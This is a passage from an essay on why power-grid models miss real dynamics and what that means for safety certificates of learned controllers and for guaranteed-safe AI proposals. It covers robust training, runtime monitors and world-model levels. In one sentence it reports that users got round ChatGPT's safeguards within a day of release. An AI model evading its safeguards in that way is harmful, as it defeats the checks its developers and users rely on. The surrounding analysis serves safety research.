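A margin for errors in X may not protect against delay. Without delay, a gain of 8 was safe even if X was really 0.16. With one step of delay, the limit at that X is 6.25, so a gain of 8 is also unstable. Two steps of delay reduce the limit to about 0.62/X.

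A wrong reactance is a parametric error, which means that the model has the right form and only needs a different value of X. The missing delay is a structural error, because no value of X would make the model correct. Between steps 2 and 3, the real voltage error goes from −0.5 to −2, a factor of 4. In the model the factor is 1 − 15X, so X would have to be −0.2, and the voltage would have to fall whenever the inverter supplied more reactive power. Even if an engineer replaced X with a range of positive values, however wide, the model would still exclude the feeder's actual behaviour.

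Ordinary tests can easily miss such an error because the delayed and undelayed models differ at each step by kX(eₜ − eₜ₋₁), which is zero whenever the voltage is steady. Even a year of data would not reveal the error if the voltage stayed steady throughout.

The distinction depends on how the engineer writes the model. Once the equations include a delay, its length is a parameter, and the engineer can put an interval around it. The engineer can instead allow for any discrepancy up to some size, whatever its cause, but cannot tell from data recorded in calm conditions how large that allowance should be.

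### Western North America, 10 August 1996

In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) compared a standard dynamic model, second by second, with a real grid collapse that affected 7.49 million customers in western North America. All three worked for the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission network. The Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC) maintained the shared model using data from individual utilities.

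At 15:42:37 a 500 kV line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and tripped. About five minutes later two smaller lines failed, and faulty protection began to disconnect 13 generating units at the McNary power plant one after another. Power started to swing between north and south. The swings grew until 15:48:52, when relays opened the main lines between Oregon and California. The western grid then broke into four islands.

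Kosterev and colleagues started the simulation from an accurate power flow for the minutes before the collapse, then applied the actual sequence of failures. The standard model predicted that the grid would survive, with a stable, well-damped response. In the simulation, the frequency dipped by only 60 per cent of the recorded amount, and voltages did not decline.

The engineers then added or changed five things:

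- **The direct-current link to Los Angeles.** The standard model had it delivering constant power. In reality, low voltage at its northern end pushed some converters to their limits, the controls switched modes, and the link began to swing with the rest of the grid.
- **Automatic generation control.** This software raises output when generation falls short. After the McNary trips it called on plants further up the Columbia River, which loaded the stressed lines even more. Dynamic simulations typically left it out.
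- **Large steam turbines.** The model assumed that they would raise their output as soon as the frequency fell, but many could not respond for minutes.
- **Voltage controls at plants on the lower Columbia.** Several of these restricted the reactive power that the plants supplied.
- **Loads.** The model treated those in the Northwest and Canada as drawing constant current, although on a hot Saturday many were motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

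With these changes the simulation came close to the recordings. The table gives the frequency and damping ratio of the voltage swings.

| Stage | Recorded | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After generation control responded | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

A damping ratio of −7.62 per cent means that each swing is about 62 per cent larger than the one before it, and each swing lasted less than five seconds.

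The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kosterev and colleagues adjusted the model to match the same event it then reproduced. They changed the loads last, because the simulation still had too much damping after all the other corrections. In a discussion published with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of the consultancy Powertech disagreed, arguing that loads and the controls on generators' magnetic fields were by far the most important elements, and that the direct-current link and generation control were not the fundamental cause. In their own simulations, the standard model had a damping ratio of 8.1 per cent. Changing the loads and adding generation control, without any motor models, reduced it to −3.2 per cent.

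Kosterev and colleagues replied that "negatively-damped oscillations can be created in a computer program in different ways", and that the Powertech load model did not account for what the loads were likely to have been. Their objection is reasonable, but it also applies, to a lesser degree, to their own estimate of the motor load. Two models could reproduce the same collapse and still give different predictions of the next one. The Powertech engineers found that retuning stabilisers at three plants in southern California would have removed the growing oscillations, while Kosterev and colleagues emphasised shortening the electrical distance between north and south and supplying more reactive power. A controller certified in one of these models would not necessarily be safe in the other.

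John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory pointed out in the same discussion that a WSCC working group had reported nearly all of the omissions years earlier, with the direct-current link as a possible exception. The group had also warned that the council was underestimating the risk of slow north–south oscillations. Kosterev and colleagues acknowledged that the council had approved recommendations from its working groups without carrying them out. Measurements on the day also gave warning, with the damping ratio falling from 8.4 per cent in the morning to 3.7 per cent after a 500 kV line tripped at 14:52 and 3.5 per cent after another tripped at 15:42. After the blackout the western council introduced regular performance tests for power plants, as *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) describes.

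The behaviour missing from the model did not cause the first failures, and simulations by Kosterev and colleagues suggest that the grid would have stayed stable if the McNary units had not tripped. But any stability certificate based on the standard model would have applied to a grid in which oscillations died out, and in the real grid they did not.

### Limits that exist only in software

The equipment missing from the 1996 model was mostly physical machinery with conventional controls. An inverter's response to a disturbance depends largely on its software, which can contain rules that can't be inferred from the laws of physics.

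On 28 September 2016, tornadoes in South Australia damaged three transmission lines, two of them about 170 kilometres apart. AEMO, the Australian market operator, found that the resulting faults caused six voltage dips on the grid within two minutes, as summarised in Parliament of South Australia (2017). Wind turbines have control software to keep them connected through such dips, and at first it worked. AGL, which owned some of the wind farms, reported that all its active turbines stayed connected through at least three faults.

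However, the software limited how many dips a turbine would ride through. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes AEMO's finding that every wind farm online rode through the faults until it reached this preset limit. Nine of them then reduced their output by a total of 456 MW, after which voltage became unstable across the system and the state lost power.

The counter behind such a limit is a state variable, like a battery's charge. Two turbines with the same wind, output and voltage can respond to the next dip in opposite ways because one has already been through more dips. A dynamic model without a counter treats every dip as the first. It could match the real turbine perfectly in every single-dip test and still wrongly predict that the turbine would survive the whole series. A more accurate impedance or a wider range of wind speeds would not correct that error.

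For a filter, this means that a contingency that was harmless a minute ago may now be harmful, even though no meter reading has changed. The N-1 rule doesn't cover this case, because the same sequence of faults brought several wind farms to their limits within a short period.

Disturbances involving solar plants near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 and 2022 provided further evidence that models omit inverter behaviour. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) reviews the facilities affected by the first disturbance one by one. *Why Aren’t We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, from ESIG, an association of grid specialists, describes inaccurate models as a recurring finding in NERC's reports and a key finding again in 2022. About 1,700 MW of inverter-based plants were involved that year, and according to ESIG, none of the plants' models could recreate the plant's response to the fault.

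This included both positive-sequence and electromagnetic transient models. Positive-sequence models simplify the grid's three phases into a single balanced wave, which makes them fast enough for studies of a whole region. Electromagnetic transient models simulate the waveform in very short steps and can represent the inverter's controls in much more detail. More detailed equations did not solve the problem, presumably because a detailed model must still include the protection functions that the manufacturer installed.

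ESIG's wording is stronger than NERC's, whose report on the 2022 event lists as unknown whether models could reproduce the behaviour. The difference matters less for a safety certificate than it sounds, because premise 2 of the safety argument is that the model covers the real grid. That premise is undermined if nobody has shown that the model includes the plant's behaviour during a fault, even without proof that the model is wrong.

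### Iberia, 28 April 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 began with rising voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first of its kind in Europe. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the operators' coordination calculations had shown that the system was N-1 secure throughout that morning.

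The calculations may have been correct under their assumptions. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish system operator, explains that the events far exceeded the N-1 criterion and that its daily calculations assumed all generators met their obligations. Absorbing reactive power holds voltage down, but ENTSO-E found that some conventional generators had not absorbed it as required. Most renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage.

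When a plant disconnected because of high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further for the others. Each loss therefore made the next more likely, which the N-1 rule does not take into account. Plants with a combined output of about 2,000 MW disconnected in three groups within 20 seconds.

In the lecture *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026), a power engineer at Imperial College London, notes that some plants disconnected for overvoltage while the transmission voltage was still below its upper limit of 435 kV. A filter that only compared bus voltages with that limit would have found no violation. The voltage inside a plant's own network can be higher than at the transmission bus, and the plant's relay responds to the voltage at the point where it takes its measurement.

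Operators' earlier actions had helped to raise the voltage. Two episodes of oscillation began at 12:03 and 12:19, and Bialek attributes the first to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. Operators responded by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, both standard remedies. These steps also reduced the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power. The swing equation that Cui, Jiang and Zhang use holds all voltages fixed, so in their model reconnecting a line can only strengthen the coupling between generators and cannot raise the voltage.

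When the frequency fell, automatic emergency systems disconnected customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. Those customers had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them made the voltage rise again. A backup controller can therefore make a failure worse if its designers did not plan for that kind of failure.

The speed of switching may have been another weakness. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning. Security tools typically run every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can make their results out of date. A learned controller would have the same problem if it acted faster than its safety check could update.

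The Iberian blackout is still weaker evidence than the 1996 blackout that grid models leave out dynamics. ENTSO-E's panel includes modelling in its recommendations on oscillations, but its main findings concern poor voltage control, manual switching and badly chosen protection settings. Nobody has published a comparison for the Iberian blackout like that of Kosterev and colleagues, who fed the actual events of 1996 into the operator's own dynamic model and found that it predicted the grid would survive.

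Engineers can add relays to a dynamic model once they know the relays matter. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) presents a security check that computes the voltage at every overvoltage relay throughout the time in which the relay could act. The check was tested on four standard networks and on a simulated 2,000-bus system with the same collapse mechanism as in Iberia. It flagged every event that caused a further trip within that time, and never classified a plant as safe if it later tripped.

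Adding relays to the model turns a structural error into a parametric one, because each relay has a threshold and a delay that engineers can check or allow a margin for. They still have to find the actual values. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings in Spain differed from the requirements, so a model that assumed the required settings would have had the wrong thresholds. Bialek adds that the causes of many trips remain unknown because operators have little information about the small generators on local networks.

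## Ways to make a guarantee cover model error, and what they cost

A certificate holds on the real grid when its model covers everything the grid can do. Engineers can try to ensure this by building possible errors into the model before they prove anything. They can also correct the model during operation, or switch to a simpler controller when the model turns out to be wrong. All of these methods have drawbacks, and all rest on an assumption that nobody can prove.

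### Robust sets

The simplest method is to require that an action be safe in several models at once. In the triangle, allowing for an unnoticed outage of the line between buses 2 and 3 lowers the largest permitted transfer by a third, from 165 to 110 MW. The lower limit applies even when the line is in service, as it is on nearly all days.

The lower cap of 110 MW covers the outage and any error in the reactances, because no such error can push the direct line's share above 1. But it does not cover a wrong rating, or equipment left off the list of possible errors. If the records omit a 30 MW generator at bus 2 and the line to bus 3 is open, the direct line carries 140 MW at the permitted transfer. An operator who also applied the N-1 rule could not certify any transfer, because losing the direct line as well would cut off bus 3.

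For safety over many steps, Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, compute a set of states that the controller can always stay inside, and build a learned frequency controller around it. Their model is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Edₜ,

where x contains the generators' angles and frequencies, u is the controller's action and d is a disturbance that can take any value in a bounded set D. They first find a region S within the grid's limits, together with a simple linear controller that keeps the state in S for every disturbance in D. In each state they then allow any action that leads back into S for every such disturbance.

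Tabas and Zhang's neural network outputs a point in a cube, and a formula stretches the cube to fit the current set of safe actions. Every output therefore maps to a safe action, and the controller does not have to solve an optimisation problem at each step. Unlike projection, the formula does not concentrate corrected actions at the limit. On a simulated 9-bus grid, the learned controller cost less to run than the linear controller and had the same guarantee. A second network, trained with penalties instead, stayed within the angle limit by the end of training but exceeded it in testing.

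The disturbance d mainly represents changing loads, but Tabas and Zhang point out that it can also absorb errors in A, B and E and in the linear approximation. A system with one variable shows what this costs. Let

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ + dₜ,

with a = 1.05, corrections u of at most 0.5 in either direction, disturbances of at most δ, and a limit of 5 on the size of x. At the edge of a region from −s to s, the strongest correction still leaves as − 0.5, to which the disturbance can add δ. The state stays inside only if as − 0.5 + δ ≤ s, which gives

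s ≤ (0.5 − δ) / (a − 1).

The region must also be at least as wide as the disturbance, so s cannot be smaller than δ.

| Largest disturbance δ | Certified region |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −5 to 5 (the whole band) |
| 0.30 | −4 to 4 |
| 0.40 | −2 to 2 |
| 0.45 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.48 | none |

Suppose that loads account for a disturbance of 0.10 and that the true a may be as high as 1.10. Within the band, the error in a changes the next state by at most 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. Setting δ to 0.35 covers both, and the certified region shrinks to −3 to 3. Treating every error as a disturbance is convenient, but it reserves capacity for the largest error at every x. Putting the range for a directly into the model gives a larger certified region, −4 to 4, because the effect of the error shrinks along with x.

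A disturbance bound large enough to cover model error can make the guarantee impossible to meet. On the feeder with a gain of 15, one step of unmodelled delay changes the next voltage error by 1.5 times the difference between the last two errors. Within a band of 5 points either side of nominal, those two errors can differ by up to 10 points, so the change can reach 15 points. A disturbance bound of 15 points would cover the delay, but no controller could keep the voltage in the band against disturbances that large.

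The guarantee therefore depends on the size of D, which Tabas and Zhang estimate from the capacity of the uncontrolled loads. The paper describes only a linear model for its simulated grid, so the tests cannot show whether that D would be large enough for a real grid. A change in topology would alter A itself, and Tabas and Zhang leave that case to future work.

### Training against a set of models

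The goal of robust training is a policy that performs acceptably in every model in a set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, defines the set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. Training then resembles a game in which the learner picks actions and an opponent picks the probabilities that hurt the learner most.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to problems with safety constraints and very many states. Each round of their method finds the model in the set that is worst for the reward and improves the policy a little against it. It then finds the model worst for the constraint and moves the policy back until the constraint holds under that model. In a small game about crossing a frozen lake, their policy met the constraint, while the two methods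 they compared it with did not.

The constraint limits an expected total, however, and does not have to hold at every step:

min over p in P of E_p[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≥ b,

where P is the set of models and b the required total. Let c be 1 whenever every line is within its limit and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99 the highest possible total is 100, and a policy that overloads a line in one step out of 100 still scores 99. Requiring a total of exactly 100 would rule this out, but the theorem allows the trained policy to fall short of the required total. With γ = 0.99 and four actions, it guarantees a shortfall below 1 only if successive policies differ by less than about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. Training in such small steps would hardly change the policy, so the support for the method comes from its experiments on toy problems.

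Many training methods penalize constraint violations and adjust the size of the penalty until the policy meets the constraint. With a single model, and under mild conditions, there is a penalty size at which the best penalized score equals the best score under the constraint. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, construct an example with two states and one uncertain probability in which no penalty size achieves this. They note that penalty-based training might still find the best safe policy, but the usual argument for why it does so no longer applies. Their own method uses no such penalty.

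According to *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), guarantees about how many samples robust training needs commonly assume a simulator that the learner can query at will, and how to do without one is an open question. On a grid, that simulator is the grid model, so such a guarantee still depends on the model it was meant to make unnecessary.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a limit on the probability of ever breaking the specification, which is closer to what a grid needs. The method samples each action in each state many times and computes an interval for the probability of every outcome. A filter then allows only actions that keep the worst-case risk within a budget. Suppose the remaining budget is 1 per cent, and an action leads to state A with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 and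 otherwise to state B. The filter can allow the action with a budget of 0.5 per cent in A and 3 per cent in B, because the worst-case average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1 per cent. If the probability of A could be as low as 0.7, the average would be 1.25 per cent and the filter would block the action with those budgets.

A robust filter allows for model error by using an interval for each probability instead of a single estimate. Every policy it allows is provably safe with the stated confidence. It can also provably allow every policy that is safe for all probabilities within the intervals, apart from a small loss of reward. In simulated games, the robust filter kept to its risk limit, while a filter that used the best single estimate of each probability often broke the limit when samples were scarce. But in one game, the robust filter could not be built from few samples because the intervals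 were so wide that no policy met the limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that an outcome that never appears in the data can still happen. In their largest experiments they sampled each action 20,000 times in each state. If none of 20,000 trials causes a failure, the 95 per cent interval for the failure probability still runs from zero to 0.018 per cent. At the upper limit, a grid controller that took this action every five minutes would cause about 19 failures a year. The usual remedy is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, so that enough samples would have revealed it. If that minimum is one in 1,000, the assumption rules out, without checking, a relay that trips wrongly once in 100,000 steps.

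### Enlarging the model until it fits the records

Conformance testing starts from recordings of the real system. Lützow and colleagues take an ordinary model, add adjustable ranges for its inputs and errors, and use a linear program to find the smallest ranges that let the model reproduce every recording.

Suppose the direct line in the triangle was recorded carrying 61 MW at a transfer of 90 MW, 79 MW at 120 MW and 97 MW at 140 MW. Its share of the transfer was then 0.678, 0.658 and 0.693. The smallest range that contains all three is 0.658 to 0.693, and the largest transfer that can be certified for that range is 158.8 MW. Covering the recorded behaviour lowers the certified transfer by only 6 MW, compared with 55 MW when allowing for a hidden outage. The reduction is small because the records include no day when the line between buses 2 and 3 was open.

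The method can also reveal that a model has the wrong form. If the direct line carries 10 MW when the transfer is zero, no share fits the reading, so the linear program has no solution. Lützow and colleagues treat this as a sign that the equations are too restrictive or that the model needs more kinds of uncertainty. An engineer could make the program solvable by adding a general error term, but could not tell from calm-day records how large that term has to be.

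Changing software can also invalidate the result. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* warns that safety properties transfer only if the program that verifies the controller computes reachable sets the same way as the program that tested conformance, or more cautiously.

Recordings cannot show behaviour that has not yet occurred. A model of a South Australian wind turbine that did not count voltage dips could still reproduce every recording that stopped short of the turbine's limit, so an engineer would have no reason to change it. The engineer could find the error only by checking the turbine's settings or testing it with more dips.

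What the data can support is a statement about probability. Let n be the number of independent recordings and k the number of ranges that the method adjusts. On average over possible sets of recordings, the chance that the model covers a new one is at least

1 − k / (n + 1).

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) likewise ties this chance to the number of test cases. For a pendulum with five ranges, Lützow and colleagues calculate that 500 recordings are enough to cover 95 per cent of new cases with near certainty, and about 1,160 to cover 98 per cent. Covering rare events takes far more recordings. Under the formula, reducing the average chance of an uncovered case to one in 100,000 takes about 500,000. At one a day, that would take nearly 1,400 years, during which the grid and its operation would have to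 stay the same.

### Learning the network while controlling it

A controller can instead begin with a wide range of possible networks and narrow it down as it works. Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology*, do this for distribution grids without loops, where inverters adjust reactive power to keep voltages within limits. Their model is

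v(t + 1) = v(t) + Xu(t) + w(t),

where v contains the squared voltages, u the changes in reactive power, and w the effect of changing loads and solar output. The matrix X depends on the topology. Its entry for buses i and j is twice the total reactance of the lines that their paths from the substation have in common, so a wrong connection shows up as wrong entries in X.

After each step, the controller compares the observed change in voltage with the change that each candidate X predicts. If the difference is larger than w could cause, it discards the candidate. If it discards the candidate it is using, it switches to the nearest remaining one. It then chooses the next action u with a margin that grows with the size of u, because an error in X changes the predicted voltage more when u is large.

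This can work quickly on a feeder with one inverter. Suppose X is between 0.05 and 0.20, and changing loads can move the voltage by at most 0.1 points. If the inverter changes its reactive power by −10 units and the voltage falls by 1.6 points, X must be between 0.15 and 0.17. If the inverter had changed its output by only −1 unit and the voltage had fallen by 0.16 points, X could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.20. Cautious actions like this second one provide little information about X. In the simulations by Yeh and colleagues, the estimate likewise improved most when voltages were furthest outside their limits.

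The controller can therefore break the voltage limits while it learns, but the theorem guarantees that it will do so only a finite number of times. If its chosen X is close enough to the true value, the margin keeps the voltages within limits. So a violation means that the chosen X was far from the true value, and the new observation forces the controller to move its choice. Because the initial set is bounded and the selection method limits how far the choice can move in total, this can happen only finitely many times.

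The theorem assumes that w is bounded, that the true X lies in the initial set, and that the inverters have enough reactive power to hold the voltages with some margin. It bounds the number of violations but not the time by which they stop. The bound is proportional to a factor that depends on how the controller picks the next candidate. For the simple method used in the experiments, with 55 buses besides the substation, the paper's formula gives a factor of about 10²⁴⁶⁰. The best method known has a factor of about 770 but takes much more computation.

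Performance in simulation was far better than that bound. Yeh and colleagues simulated a 56-bus network from the utility Southern California Edison, using a day of load and solar data at six-second intervals (14,400 steps). The table shows the average number of steps, over four random starting points, in which any voltage was outside its limits.

| Known at the start | Linear model | AC equations |
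|---|---|---|
| Only a broad range for X | 662 | 16 |
| Connections among the first 14 buses | 917 | 0.5 |
| Connections and line values among the first 14 buses | 1,086 | 0.5 |
| The whole network | 88 | 0 |

In the simulation with the AC equations, the controller had almost no knowledge of the network and broke a limit in about 0.1 per cent of steps. In the linear simulation it broke a limit in 4.6 per cent of steps, and the worst voltages were on average about 1.5 per cent of nominal beyond the limit. The linear case was hard because even a controller that knew the future would have needed 0.238 megavars from the inverters in each direction, and they had only 0.24. The theorem's third assumption requires more than 0.528. So the experiments show that the method can work outside the conditions of its theorem, but they do not confirm the guarantee.

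If the topology changes during operation, new observations may rule out every remaining candidate. Yeh and colleagues treat an empty set as proof that the network has changed, and the controller starts again from the original set. This worked in a linear simulation in which two lines were replaced at midday. However, each restart permits a new series of violations, and they note that some distribution grids may be reconfigured every hour. A guarantee of finitely many mistakes is suitable when the voltage only briefly leaves its limits, but it is of little use where a single mistake can trip a line and start a cascade.

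### Detecting a wrong model in time

A runtime monitor compares measurements with the model's predictions and calls in a backup controller when they disagree. Let t_d be the longest time the monitor may take to raise the alarm, and t_s the time the backup then needs to take effect. Suppose the grid is a distance m from a limit and approaches it at a rate of at most r. By the time the backup takes effect, the grid may have moved r(t_d + t_s). If it can drift a further distance q before the backup turns it round, the limit holds when

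r(t_d + t_s) + q < m.

Writing t_h for (m − q)/r, the time until harm can no longer be prevented, this becomes

t_d + t_s < t_h.

A larger margin leaves more time to detect a change, but that time shrinks as the dynamics get faster. A monitor that runs every five minutes can take five minutes to detect a change that happens just after a check. The accidents in the earlier sections show how often detection within five minutes would have been soon enough.

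| Event | Time available |
|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003: from the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line to the start of the cascade | 61 minutes |
| Southwest, 2011: from the loss of the 500 kV line to the loss of both transformers | under 40 seconds |
| Western North America, 1996: for swings to grow fivefold at the rate just before the break-up | 15 seconds |
| Iberia, 2025: for three groups of plants to disconnect | 20 seconds |

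A five-minute monitor would have left time to act only in Ohio. A faster monitor does not always help, because some errors take time to recognise. Each swing in 1996 lasted about 4.6 seconds, so a monitor that needed three swings to distinguish growing swings from random variation would have used about 14 of the 15 seconds.

A monitor cannot catch some errors before the limit is broken. If the line between buses 2 and 3 opens unnoticed during a 150 MW transfer, the load on the direct line jumps from 100 to 150 MW at once. The monitor can then ensure only that the overload ends before it does damage. Suppose the conductor can stand 150 MW for 15 minutes, the monitor takes up to five minutes to respond, and the generators can then reduce the transfer by 10 MW a minute. The load is back at 110 MW within nine minutes, which is soon enough. But if a relay opens the line at 115 MW, the backup has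 only a fraction of a second to act. The time to harm therefore depends on the relay's setting, which the model may also have wrong.

Monitoring also works only if the error shows up in the measurements. For a state x, the model predicts readings Hx. If the real network produces readings z, and some state c in the model satisfies Hc = z, the estimator returns c with no mismatch between predicted and measured readings. This is why meters at the buses alone could not reveal the open line in the triangle. More accurate meters or more readings from the same places would not help.

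A fourth meter, on the direct line, can reveal the error, and a more accurate meter reveals it more clearly. A standard test for bad data adds up the squared mismatches, each divided by the meter's expected variance. With four meters and two unknown angles, the total exceeds 9.2 in 1 per cent of runs when the model is right. The table gives the totals at a transfer of 150 MW, without random noise.

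| Error in the model | Meters accurate to 2 MW | Meters accurate to 5 MW |
|---|---|---|
| An open line recorded as in service | 511 | 82 |
| True reactance through bus 2 is 50% above the record | 32 | 5 |

With the less accurate meters, the monitor would catch the wrong switch status but miss the wrong reactance, although that error also overloads the direct line, at 112.5 MW. A lower threshold would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. Even at a threshold of 9.2, a monitor that runs every five minutes would raise about 1,050 false alarms a year. Reducing this to one a year would require a threshold of 23.

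This test never detects wrong ratings, and it can't detect a relay setting or a turbine's limit on voltage dips until that setting or limit takes effect, when an accident may already be under way. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI also use runtime monitors, which likewise have to be able to detect the model error and do so early enough for a response.

The backup controller needs its own safety argument, preferably one that does not rely on the part of the model that is in doubt. In the triangle, a backup that limits the transfer to 110 MW is safe whichever single line is out. In Iberia, by contrast, automatically disconnecting customers made the voltage problem worse. The backup must also be able to return the grid to safety after a delay of t_d + t_s. The filter therefore has to keep the grid out of any state in which the backup would act too late, which restricts the learned controller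 even when the model is right.

### Keeping grid models up to date

Someone also has to check the recorded settings and ratings against the equipment, and binding standards in North America require this. After several disturbances in which solar and wind plants did not behave as their models predicted, FERC ordered NERC to write new standards for plants that connect through inverters. FERC's *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), known as Order 901, covers data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and plant performance. FERC gave NERC until 4 November 2026 to submit the last of the new standards.

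Texas RE, which oversees reliability standards in Texas, reports in *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* that FERC had approved the standards on performance and disturbance monitoring by July 2025. The package on data and models followed on 19 February 2026. The standards on planning and operational studies were still unfinished. In its *IBRWG Update* (2026), ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, gave 19 March 2026 as the target for releasing drafts for comment, less than eight months before the deadline.

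FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) defines verification as checking a model's structure and parameters against the plant's design and settings, and validation as comparing simulations with measurements. Verification can find a limit on voltage dips that has never been triggered, if the plant's documents mention it, while validation can find undocumented behaviour only after it has happened.

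Owners of inverter-based plants will have to supply detailed electromagnetic transient models as well as the simpler positive-sequence ones. Older plants are exempt from supplying the detailed model if the manufacturer no longer supports it. Six grid operators objected that they could not assess their systems accurately without these models. NERC replied that owners could find out how their plants respond to large disturbances only by deliberately stressing them, which could endanger the grid. FERC kept the exemption and noted that planners can use generic models instead. For the exempt plants, premise 2 will therefore rest on how similar equipment behaves elsewhere.

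ESIG found that no plant model could reproduce the 2022 Odessa disturbance. Investigators examined those plants after they had responded badly to a fault, so the finding probably overstates the share of all plant models that would fail a validation test.

The paperwork costs little compared with lost transmission capacity. FERC estimates that annual reviews and record-keeping under the main data standard will take the whole industry 26,704 hours and cost about $1.7 million, excluding the cost of building and testing the models. Planners must compare their system models with actual behaviour at least once every 24 months, both in steady state and during a disturbance. If a plant's owner changes a setting the day after a comparison and tells nobody, the model can stay wrong for two years, or longer if the next disturbance doesn't trigger that setting. A controller that acts every five minutes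 would make about 210,000 decisions in two years.

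## Guaranteed-safe AI: the proposal, the objection to its world model and the reply

Grid engineers know roughly what a grid model has to contain, even if they sometimes get a switch or a relay setting wrong. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would require proofs about systems whose actions could affect people, markets and living cells, and nobody has a comparable list of what a model of those must contain. Supporters think adequate models are possible for many important uses. Critics doubt it, so the dispute is about premise 2 of the safety argument, that the model covers the real system.

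### The proposal

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building artificial general intelligence (AGI) that provably satisfies requirements set by humans. They called this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) described a wider family of approaches, which they named guaranteed safe AI.

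Dalrymple and colleagues start from the fact that testers can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

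Besides the AI, a guaranteed-safe system would have three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the model. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the specification always holds. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the weakest of the three is an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computing time.

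The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output instead of the network that produced it, as the action filter does on a grid. This answers one objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, largely agrees, but *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) explains that the approach does not need a proof about the large network.

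The definition in the 2024 paper requires the model to cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that matter to the specification, and to over-approximate them where feasible. Premise 2 is therefore part of the definition, and a system whose model leaves out a relevant relay does not qualify, however good its proof is. The critics' main question is whether anyone can meet this condition outside a few narrow fields.

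Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The table adds a possible grid example for each level.

| Level | World model | Example on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on past operation, with no filter |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts line flows |
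| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by humans | Software that proposes possible networks and weighs them by the measurements |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | A model in which engineers have checked every line, switch and relay |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Power-flow equations with a proven limit on their error |
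| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | "The controller never orders a transfer above 163 MW" |

Level 5 suits only modest specifications, although it sounds the most ambitious. The example concerns the controller's output, so it stays true whatever the grid does, but it doesn't establish whether 163 MW is safe. A developer can mix the levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of the sensors and a weaker one of the people who use the system.

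People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check all of them. This works well on a grid. The verified controller in the triangle was safe for every demand forecast between 140 and 160 MW, regardless of why customers wanted the power.

It works much less well for a specification such as "the chatbot never gives harmful advice". Whether advice does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. If the model includes everything a reader might do, some of those actions are harmful whatever the message was, so the verifier has to reject every message. If the model excludes some actions, someone has to justify excluding them.

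### Can a simplified model support a guarantee?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and rules, not to the world. Ammann quotes his claim that guarantees will "at best pertain only to severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would then reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

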